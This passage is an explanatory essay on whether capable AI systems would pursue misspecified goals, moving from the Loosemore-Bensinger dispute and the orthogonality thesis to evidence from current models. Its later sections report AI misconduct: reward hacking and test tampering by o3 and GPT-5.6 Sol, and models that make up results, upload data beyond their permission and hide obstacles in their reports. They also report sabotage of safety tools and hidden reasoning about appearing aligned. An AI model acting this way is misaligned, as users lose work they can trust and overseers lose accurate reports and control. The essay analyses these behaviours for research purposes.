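- Work out how preferences work in general, and program the machine to discover ours and satisfy them.
- Work out what humans prefer, and write that into the machine directly.

The first method is attractive because the machine does the hard work. Bensinger doubts that it would be easier. The first version of the machine may be too simple to understand an order to start understanding orders. Meaning may be thousands of separate problems, some of them harder than ethics, and a theory of what people mean may already require a theory of what they want. These doubts are less convincing now, because developers have since obtained much of this understanding by training language models on text, without any such theory. Bensinger also objects that a machine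 can understand a command perfectly and still lack the goal of carrying it out as its makers would wish, and this objection doesn't depend on his earlier doubts.

His main argument is that people have to write the first version, which he calls the seed, before any superintelligence exists to advise them. Their imperfect understanding of their own values goes into the seed's goal, which continues to direct the machine long after it understands those values better than they do. They could try telling the seed to replace its goal with a better one as soon as it is intelligent enough to know what "better" means. But that instruction is also code, and it needs some test of what counts as better. If the test is slightly wrong, the machine will follow it and adopt the wrong goal. If programmers can write a test that reliably leads to what they intend, they have already solved the problem.

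This is a strong reply to anyone who expects the finished machine to rescue its makers from their own mistake. It is weaker if engineers build a series of machines and use what each one understands to correct the next. Bensinger's argument then works only if a machine escapes their control before they have made enough corrections. He expected this because far more people were working on intelligence than on safe goals, and because intelligence helps with almost any goal and benevolence with very few. He also thought a program that is only slightly good at improving itself can keep improving, but a half-good machine that revises its own morality is at least as likely to get worse.

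### Loosemore says he was misread

Loosemore replied in the comments that he had never made the argument Bensinger was refuting, which was that a machine too stupid to understand an order to be friendly must be too stupid to be dangerous. His objection, he said, was that his opponents imagine a utility function that makes the machine behave wildly incoherently about happiness, yet expect the same machine to be brilliantly coherent when it plots against the people trying to switch it off. He asked why it should pass every other test "with flying colors" and fail the one on happiness "like a village idiot", and said that his opponents had to prove it could.

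The complaint is only partly fair. The passage Bensinger quoted is about what a machine could and couldn't understand, and so is Loosemore's correction. The correction describes an AI that "cannot even understand" that making people happy involves giving them some say, and that misses everything literature teaches about the contradictions in our idea of happiness. Bensinger's answer applies to both failures, because his genie could have understood all of this, including the literature.

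Loosemore then restated the argument in a form he thought nobody could misread. A machine tells its programmers that its goal is a certain class of results, and describes the class at length. The description fits what the goal code does, so everyone is satisfied. One day the code prescribes an action that violates every feature of the description. The machine takes the action even though it can see the inconsistency.

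One reader replied that the machine's code had always been directed at a different goal from the one the machine described. The two matched only while the machine's options were limited. When its options changed, the machine kept pursuing the goal in its code, which was perfectly coherent. Another reader gave the example of a robot that has to fetch a banana from behind some guards as quickly as possible. If it has money, it buys the banana. If it becomes more intelligent, it finds a route that keeps it out of sight, and if somebody gives it a plasma cannon, it shoots the guards. Its behaviour changes completely, but its goal stays the same and nothing in it has broken.

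The banana robot example also counters Loosemore's point that such incoherence would show up everywhere. The robot can have a goal that leaves out the guards' lives and still have accurate knowledge of routes and prices.

Loosemore said he was bound by his opponents' terms. In their story the machine sincerely believes that it is making people happy, and he cited a radio interview in which Muehlhauser described it that way. If the machine really has that goal, forcing a drip on people who object is a mistake by its own standard. He was right to hold his opponents to their wording, and some of them had been careless. But the reader replied that the whole difficulty is getting the machine to have that goal, so a story that assumes the goal leaves out the part that worries people.

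### An infallible goal

The argument resumed in 2015 in the comments on Loosemore's longer LessWrong essay, where one commenter denied that Yudkowsky believed anything like the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The commenter said Yudkowsky's machine would listen to the protests, update its beliefs, and know that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. It would carry on because they never programmed it to care about that.

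Another commenter then suggested that Loosemore had found a real assumption but misnamed it. The scenarios assume an infallible goal. The machine may doubt any of its beliefs, but it never treats its goal as something that could be mistaken.

The commenter gave two examples of machines that accept correction only on questions their goals leave open. In the first, programmers tell the nanny to make human brain chemistry resemble a state extracted from training data as closely as possible. Telling this nanny about human rights or true happiness won't change its plans, since neither is a fact about brain chemistry, though it might accept advice on dosage. In the second, the machine must do whatever its programmers say will make people happy. If they persuade it that it misunderstood them, it will change its plans. But nobody can persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead, because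 its goal mentions only the programmers.

Another commenter compared a badly written goal to faulty arithmetic built into a machine's hardware. Each time the machine checked a sum, it would use the same faulty circuit and get the same wrong answer. The comparison makes the defenders' case look weaker than it is. Faulty arithmetic leads to false predictions, so a machine that counted its stock or built a bridge would eventually find that something was wrong. It could not discover a badly written goal this way, because a goal makes no predictions that an observation could contradict.

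### A formula, or a meaning to be discovered

By this stage the two sides were using the word "goal" differently. Loosemore's critics meant a rule in the program that scores outcomes, however detailed. Loosemore and a few others meant an outline, such as "make people happy", which the machine fills in from everything it learns about people and from what they tell it. One participant observed that each side was drawing correct conclusions from its own assumption. A machine can learn what happiness is without its goal changing if the goal is a separate component, but if the goal is part of the same network as everything else the machine knows, it is hard to see what would keep it separate from that knowledge.

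An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose two machines can each choose between the drip and a utopia. If happiness is the amount of dopamine in people's brains, the drip scores 100 and the utopia 60. If happiness is a life that people would choose, the drip scores 0 and the utopia 90. The first machine's goal is the dopamine formula. The second machine's goal is to make people happy, whatever that turns out to mean. At first it is 90% sure that happiness means dopamine, but after the protests it is only 20% sure.

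| Machine | Drip | Utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, before the protests | 100 | 60 |
| Fixed formula, after the protests | 100 | 60 |
| Meaning to be discovered, before the protests | 90 | 63 |
| Meaning to be discovered, after the protests | 20 | 84 |

Both machines receive the same protests and learn the same facts about people, but only the second changes its plan. The second machine is close to the one Loosemore has in mind, and it isn't mysterious.

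The second machine still has a fixed rule for deciding what counts as evidence about the meaning of "happy". If the rule is that "happy" means whatever people say it means once the machine has finished with them, the machine can rewire them before asking. The commenter who had proposed the infallible goal argued more generally that if a machine can change its mind about what to value, the process by which it does so is its real fixed value. An opponent objected that this stretches the word "value", because a program that crashes is also following its code, and nobody says that crashing was its goal. The objection is right about ordinary usage, but the rule for settling what "happy" means still determines what happens to people, whether or not we call it a value.

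Loosemore considered the distinction between final and instrumental goals fairly artificial. If a machine revises only its instrumental goals, he said, programmers could remedy the problem by making friendliness an instrumental goal, which the machine would then revise in response to evidence of misbehaviour. When somebody asked what the final goal would be, he suggested a long, "vague and generous" statement about friendliness, avoiding extremes and leaving people alone, though he didn't believe in goals written as sentences. The questioner remarked that this came close to telling the machine to do it right.

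Letting a machine revise too much is also dangerous. One commenter warned that after many rewrites nobody could say what its goals would be. Another asked what would happen if a machine had to avoid anything that contradicted its general knowledge. Such a machine would know that people die, so it might refuse to help anyone who wanted to cure ageing. The machine has to be able to tell which of the facts it learns are reasons to change its plans.

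The abstract of Loosemore's 2014 paper calls all these scenarios "logically incoherent". That is true in one case. It is contradictory to say that a machine chooses the drip if it plans competently, has the goal of doing what people mean, has no other goal that outweighs this one, and knows that people don't mean the drip. But the machine that Yudkowsky and Bensinger describe has a different goal, which conflicts only with what its makers intended.

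Loosemore came close to accepting this in 2015. He wrote that with certain planning mechanisms "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" that his opponents described. He wasn't worried, because he still expected such a machine to fail during development. That may be true, but it is an engineering prediction that people can test by building capable planners with separately specified goals.

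### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom had already stated the critics' position in general form in 2012. His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any degree of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of final goals are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and calculating the digits of pi for ever.

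The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also points out that the thesis is about what is possible. It doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a good one.

This reply resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without wanting to act on any of them. Bostrom says that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even have a design so alien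 that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers give the word. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man could still be excellent at planning, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

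So the thesis answers the claim that an intelligent machine with a terrible goal is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then treat it as making hostile AI probable. The criticism is fair where people do this. To argue that the Dopamine Drip is likely, a defender needs the separate arguments about how hard it is to specify human values, or evidence about what training produces.

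### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different objection. They reduce the case for worry to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true by itself, but that the two use "intelligence" in different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find good means to a given end.

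They argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. People have general intelligence, and they reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same. A purely instrumental system might be unable to, but then it is hard to see why it would threaten anybody. Programs that play Go better than any human are no danger, because they can't take anything beyond the board into account. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when it steps outside the game and reasons about electricity, money and its opponents' minds. An adult playing against a child can also step outside the game, and may reconsider the goal of winning and decide that it would be kinder to lose.

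Müller and Cannon use a superintelligent Go player to illustrate the problem. The people who fear it expect it to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant to its goal would stop before questioning the goal. They still accept that a very capable instrumental system could do enormous damage, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

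Häggström's reply (2021), *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and might sometimes do so, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A machine considering whether to protect ecosystems instead of making paperclips still has the goal of making paperclips, so it would choose whichever goal leads to more of them, which is nearly always its current one.

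Like Omohundro, he allows exceptions. Suppose a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts ecosystem protection as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine will then rewrite its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the claim that some thoughts are closed to the Go player. It can certainly consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but it may not agree, because a more intelligent thinker also rejects more falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means games of Go won, he says, the claim about killing is false for this machine. His argument doesn't really need this reading, which makes the machine sound as if it had misunderstood an ordinary moral statement. His answer is better when he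 supposes that "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments, because the machine can then agree that killing everyone would violate them and still have no reason to care.

Commenters on LessWrong said much the same when one of the two philosophers posted their argument there as *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One wrote that agents can consider whatever propositions they like, "but that doesn't mean they'll be moved by them". Another asked readers to imagine that everyone they love is in a secret prison, that the people around them are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners go free only if White wins a certain game of Go. Someone who believed this might bribe, rob and lie without having lost any understanding of honesty. The story shows how someone can understand every thought on Müller and Cannon's list and still give most of them no weight. It doesn't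 show what a machine without any such feeling would do, because the person in the story acts from love.

Other replies used human examples. Andrew Wiles spent years proving Fermat's last theorem and a Buddhist may spend a lifetime seeking nirvana, so general intelligence seems compatible with very different goals, some of them extremely stable. Müller and Cannon could answer that both can reflect on what they are doing. But their argument also requires that reflection lead intelligent agents towards goals that are safe for humanity. When a commenter raised this, someone on the philosophers' side replied only that the results of reflection wouldn't be random. The commenter pointed out that they could be both predictable and terrible, for example if thoughtful machines tended to conclude that humans had enslaved them.

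Häggström thinks most of his reasoning would fail if three things were true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and doubts it. He admits that his own case is slightly circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which the Tall Order denies. Even if the Tall Order were true, it might not save anyone. If the true morality says only to maximise pleasure, the machine would have a moral reason to turn human bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram, which is much the same result as the Golem Genie's.

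Stuart Armstrong, who commented on Häggström's draft, suggested a position between the two extremes. A machine that revises its goal will go on doing so until it reaches one that it keeps. On Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any goal could be such a stopping point, and on the Tall Order there is only one. If there are a few, designers have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies. They would have to find out which stopping points are good for people, and give the machine a starting goal close enough to one of those that its own reflection would bring it to that goal.

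## Whether language models that follow instructions answer the argument

Most of the machines in this dispute have a component that scores outcomes, which their makers wrote by hand or trained separately. Nobody builds general-purpose AI systems that way today. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the developers score the attempts and adjust the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The finished model contains no utility function that anyone could read and check.

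Newer critics think language models that follow instructions undermine the Dopamine Drip and Smiley Tiling arguments. If you ask a current model how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will tell you to call the fire brigade, even if you haven't told it to avoid explosions.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, gave the fullest version of this criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He accepts that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their MIRI colleague Nate Soares never expected machines to be unable to understand human values. He focuses on another problem they described, value identification, which is the problem of producing a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones reliably enough for a machine to maximise it safely.

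A machine that merely understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answers when people ask whether something is good or bad, and Barnett judged its answers nearly as good as an average person's. He therefore expected developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask for a verdict, and use the verdict as the missing function. By "adequate" he meant about as good as human judgement. He thought it unreasonable to demand more, since Yudkowsky's story of the burning building was about the judgements an ordinary person would make.

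Barnett also says that someone might fail to do what you want either because your instructions don't capture your intention or because they don't want to obey you. He says that MIRI's researchers expected both problems to be hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett reads Bensinger's essay about the genie in the same way. That genie cares a great deal about the goal its makers wrote but not about what they intended.

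On this reading, a model that does what people mean is evidence against a difficulty that the defenders did predict. Barnett suspects that they expected machines to understand language only shortly before becoming dangerous, when it would be too late to use that understanding. Some evidence supports his suspicion. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has since conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

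A year later Barnett restated his point, which many readers had taken to be that MIRI expected machines to be stupid. He wrote that LLMs usually carry out instructions as the user intended, not to some literal extreme, and that the old worry about misspecified goals therefore fits current models poorly. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that its behaviour solves the problem for much more capable systems.

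Barnett's argument bears most directly on one of the five premises, that there is a gap between the machine's goal and what people want. The gap is much smaller if the goal is to follow instructions as the person giving them meant them than if it is to maximize the number of smiles. How much smaller depends on whether the verdicts stay reliable when a powerful system searches for outcomes that score well on them.

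Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets a better mark from the judging model than any good plan. A system that considers ten plans has about one chance in a thousand of finding such a plan. A system that considers a million will probably find about a hundred and will choose one of them. The judge is equally accurate in both cases. Human-level judgement may therefore be good enough for checking ordinary proposals, but maximising the judge's marks may still be unsafe.

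### A written constitution as checking code

Developers already use a model's own judgement to train it. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles in ordinary English, which they called a constitution. The training then had two stages:

- The model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers.
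- The model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, which supplied the scores for reinforcement learning.

This resembles the checking code that Loosemore proposed, which would compare a machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. In both, people state their intentions in plain language and rely on the machine's general knowledge to interpret them. Nobody has to define "harm" in a programming language, which is where the rules for the Golem Genie failed. Loosemore deserves some credit for insisting that a machine could use its knowledge of context to interpret what people mean, although the developers got that knowledge from text rather than from a design like his.

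Loosemore's code, however, would examine each plan before the machine acted and could stop it, whereas a constitution shapes the model during training, and afterwards nothing forces the model to consult it. The constitution also produces a score for training to raise, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's example of maximising the programmers' satisfaction than to a rule that requires their approval. Because the judge and the trained system come from the same model, they are likely to share misunderstandings.

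A separate program that reviews an agent's actions while it works would be closer to what Loosemore wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, has separate sections on whether the model respects automated review and warnings. This question did not arise for Loosemore because he gave his checking code final authority over every plan.

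### Reward and what a network learns

The million-plans example assumes that the trained system searches for whatever gets the best mark. Alex Turner, whose theorems about power came up earlier, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that training doesn't generally produce such a system.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network. When an attempt earns a high reward, the adjustment makes the computations behind it more likely to happen again. The network usually doesn't receive the number as an input, and training doesn't require the network to have any concept of reward, let alone pursue it. Even a system that understands reward needn't seek more of it. A person who knows how strongly a drug would act on the brain's reward circuits may refuse it for that reason.

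As a simplified example, suppose a model solves programming tasks by two methods. It usually writes an honest solution, which passes the tests 40% of the time. In one attempt out of 1,000, it tampers with the tests, which succeeds 95% of the time. After each round of training, each method's share of attempts is proportional to its previous share times its success rate. The odds of tampering then grow by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, each round, and after eight rounds the model tampers in about half of its attempts.

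If the model never tampers, the share stays at zero, however well tampering would have scored. This supports Turner. Training can only strengthen what a system has already done or something closely related, so a system doesn't start drugging people merely because that would earn the highest possible reward. But the reward still matters, because the same example shows that a rare trick that scores well can become a habit even if nothing in the network represents the score.

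Turner's argument therefore counts against the kind of fixed goal the stories describe, in which the machine pursues exactly the measure its designers chose. It does not show what a trained system will pursue instead.

### The defenders' reply

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this and still draw a grim conclusion. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can choose what a system will end up wanting. If the reward doesn't become the system's goal, even a developer who finds a perfect reward can't count on the system having the right goal.

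Yudkowsky and Soares mainly draw a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, which left their descendants with a taste for sweet things. For most of human history, sweet food also provided energy, so people behaved as if they wanted the energy. The difference between wanting sweetness and wanting energy appeared only once people could make sweeteners such as sucralose, which provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to find its own equivalents of sucralose, and they expect these not to involve people.

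The comparison with natural selection shows that training can install a substitute for what it rewards. It is much weaker evidence of how often this will happen in AI. Developers can examine a model's behaviour, describe what they want in words the model understands, and train it again when they find a substitute. Natural selection did none of this for our ancestors. But developers can correct only the substitutes they notice, and a future machine may be able to create options that no test included.

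The other part of the reply is that weak systems were always expected to obey. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a long period in which smarter machines are safer, followed by one in which smarter machines are more dangerous. In one of his examples, a machine that wants to make its project's sponsor happy behaves well, without pretending, until it is intelligent enough to think of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

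If both sides expected GPT-4 to behave well, its good behaviour can't settle the argument, but it might still be evidence for the side that expected it more confidently. Suppose optimists would have put the chance that a model like GPT-4 would follow people's intentions at 90%, and pessimists at 60%. Someone who began undecided should now think the optimists are 60% likely to be right. Barnett asks for about this kind of change. He thinks the defenders should become somewhat more hopeful, but he doesn't ask them to declare the problem solved.

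In a discussion of Bostrom's example, a critic objected that the models of the time could barely pursue long-term goals, so they weren't the sort of system anybody had warned about. Barnett agreed that they were only slightly agentic. He predicted that models would become much more agentic over the next few years, as developers trained them with 10 to 1,000 times as much computing power, but would remain roughly as corrigible (accepting of correction and shutdown). This prediction is testable, and developers have since built far more capable agents.

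### When the model knows what the user wanted

The clearest evidence about whether models act on what they understand comes from programming tasks, which a computer usually scores. Reward hacking means scoring well in training or testing without doing the task that developers wanted to measure.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported how often OpenAI's o3 model did this on two sets of tasks. It found reward hacking in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on the larger set, which was mostly ordinary software work, and in 39 of 128 (about 30%) on a smaller set of difficult AI research tasks. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring program.

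In one case, METR asked for a program that would carry out a calculation as fast as possible. o3 searched the running test's memory for the answer the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with how the test measured time.

After attempts like these, METR asked o3 whether its actions matched the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten. This is close to a small-scale version of Bensinger's genie, and it counts against any claim that being able to identify people's intentions is enough to make a model follow them. It also supports the premise of a gap, since o3 got a high score without producing a fast program.

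The ten answers are limited evidence, because o3 gave them afterwards. A model that can recognise a cheat when asked about it may not have represented it as a cheat while writing the code. People also sometimes fail to recognise that they are cheating until later, although this would be hard to believe of a programmer who had searched the examiner's memory for the answer.

The tests also provide little evidence of how o3 would treat people. Loosemore asked why a machine should fail on human happiness alone and pass every other test. o3's failures weren't confined to one subject, and they came mostly where an automatic score was visible and the honest method was hard. It did the work on most of the other tasks.

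### Whether plain instructions help

If models cheat because they misread what the user would allow, an explicit instruction should stop them. METR tried several such instructions on one of the research tasks, including requests not to cheat and to use only methods the user intended. o3 still cheated in at least 70% of the attempts, whatever the wording.

Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini found a much larger effect with *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which changes the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written description of the task. A program that follows the description can't pass these tests, so a pass shows that the model ignored the description or tampered with the tests. In one version, based on repairs to real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. A stricter instruction to follow the description and stop if the tests were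 wrong reduced GPT-5's cheating from more than 85% to about 1% on shorter programming problems, but helped much less with the repairs.

The reduction to 1% fits Barnett's picture well. GPT-5 had apparently treated passing the tests as what the user wanted, and it changed its behaviour when the user said otherwise. The o3 result doesn't fit well. A safeguard that depends on the model, the task and the wording is useful to a programmer who can check the work, but it wouldn't reassure anybody who had to rely on it and had only one chance.

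NIST, the US standards agency, found that more capable models generally cheated more in the experiments with impossible tests. This resembles the original argument's prediction that a better planner with the same goal gives a worse result. The match is only partial, because the more capable models also had different training and may not have had the same goal. The finding still suggests that capability alone doesn't remove the problem, contrary to what Hibbard and Loosemore expected.

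All such rates depend on what counts as cheating and how researchers look for it. NIST counts some cases in which a model broke no explicit rule, without deciding whether the model should have known better. In one of its examples, agents being tested on repairing software looked through the project's history and found information about later versions of the code. A human programmer might well do the same and consider it legitimate research. *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, looks for cheating using extra tests that the model never sees, other models as judges, a check for edited test files, and human review. It reports that some models wrote the expected answers directly into their programs. It also reports that the best detection method depends on whether the aim is to reduce errors in a benchmark or to find every case of cheating.

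### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

Cheating on programming tests is very different from drugging people. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour picks up others.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues began with a model trained only to predict text. They gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so the test program recorded a pass although no test had run.

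When the model learned to use the tricks, it also began to behave worse on every other misalignment test the researchers gave it, although none of the training had rewarded this other behaviour. In one test, they asked it to work on the code for an AI safety research project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and the detectors it built were on average only 65% as effective as those from a model without this training. When they asked it about its goals, half of its answers involved hidden reasoning about how to seem better aligned than it was.

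The researchers then applied the usual safety training, using chatbot-style conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in such conversations but stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent on more complicated tasks. Anyone judging the model by its conversation would have missed the misalignment, which is a problem for the part of Barnett's case that rests on how well GPT-4 answers ethical questions.

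The researchers had more success when they added a sentence to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting and would help them study it. The model still cheated at nearly every opportunity, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that the model had learned from its training text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and that permission weakened this association.

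Both sets of runs rewarded the same tricks, and the models used them about equally often, but one sentence made the models very different in other respects. This supports Turner's claim that a reward doesn't simply become the goal. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, since the developers never rewarded sabotage but got a model that committed it. Among the five premises, the result weakens the idea that a system will pursue exactly the measure its designers chose, and strengthens the idea that what it pursues may differ from what people want.

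The experiment partly supports Loosemore. He was right that goals and general knowledge aren't neatly separate in a network of associations. But he expected thousands of constraints to fail independently, and a single lesson about programming weakened many of them together. The researchers had taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks on which cheating worked, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

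### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

A year after its report on o3, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and found so much cheating that it couldn't get a reliable result. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

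METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

An example with invented numbers shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, solves it honestly in four, cheats in four and fails in two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, and the task lies beyond its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. If the researchers exclude the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is four out of six, or 67%. For several of METR's long tasks, excluding those attempts left none.

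METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a sound measurement. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of comparable models. It also warned that the wording of the tasks and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

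The result is good evidence for two of the premises. The model searched widely enough to find routes the task writers had tried to close, and it got high scores without doing what they wanted. The result is weaker evidence that the model had any fixed goal, such as raising its score. The tricks could equally be habits that training had strengthened, as in the example of tampering with tests. The tests also gave the model no great power over anyone and didn't cover whether it would resist having its goals changed.

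### How often models do what people mean

Programming tests with hidden answers are a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. To measure that, OpenAI used a method it calls deployment simulation, in which researchers take records of real work with an earlier model and let the new model respond instead. According to Transformer, OpenAI applied this to coding tasks from its own employees. In 0.251% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in a way that a sensible user wouldn't have expected and would have strongly objected to. For example, it uploaded sensitive data to unapproved services and made up research results.

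The researchers therefore detected nothing so serious in about 399 of every 400 tasks. This strongly supports Barnett's claim about ordinary behaviour, since models that resembled the Outcome Pump would be unusable. But the figure leaves out smaller departures from what people wanted, and somebody who gave the model 20 tasks every working day would still expect about one serious violation every four weeks.

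OpenAI attributed the violations to "overeagerness to complete the task" and "interpreting user instructions too permissively". The model tended to treat anything the user hadn't ruled out as allowed. This is a mild form of the problem with the chess robot's goal, which also leaves things out. The violation rate was higher than for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.5, even though the newer model was more capable. Training can also miss what people want when models learn from users' ratings to flatter them, and this bears more directly on the drip and the smiles.

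### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model had become worse at staying within people's intentions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, because it would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

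GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before the task is done. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reports its work to the user.

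Training could create this trade-off. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 obstacles, of which 950 are ordinary faults that the user would want it to get around and 50 are deliberate limits. If the score counts only finished tasks, an agent that gets around all 1,000 will beat one that stops at the 50 limits. To correct this, the developers need a score that distinguishes the deliberate limits from the faults. The agent may know which are which, but that won't help unless training rewards it for acting on that knowledge.

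These reports support the premise of a gap, but they give no rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the problem was or compare it with the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the company planned to investigate the cause of the regression. That suggests it didn't yet know the cause, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers can't reliably choose what training will produce.

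The decision also counts against the stories because, in them, nobody can correct the machine once it has started. OpenAI's staff still had that power. They found the fault, kept the model from the public and went on working on it, and there is no report that the model tried to prevent this. The case therefore weakens the premise that nothing causes the goal to be revised, at least for models at this level. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which shows that OpenAI's control over them was far from complete.

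OpenAI released the next models in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on what it calls blocker deception. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's summary, which says that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. The evidence since GPT-4 on Barnett's prediction is therefore mixed. More capable agents haven't become steadily less obedient, but each improvement in capability has required new work to keep them within bounds, and one model failed OpenAI's own standard. Staying within scope is also only part of being corrigible, so these results alone can't settle the prediction.

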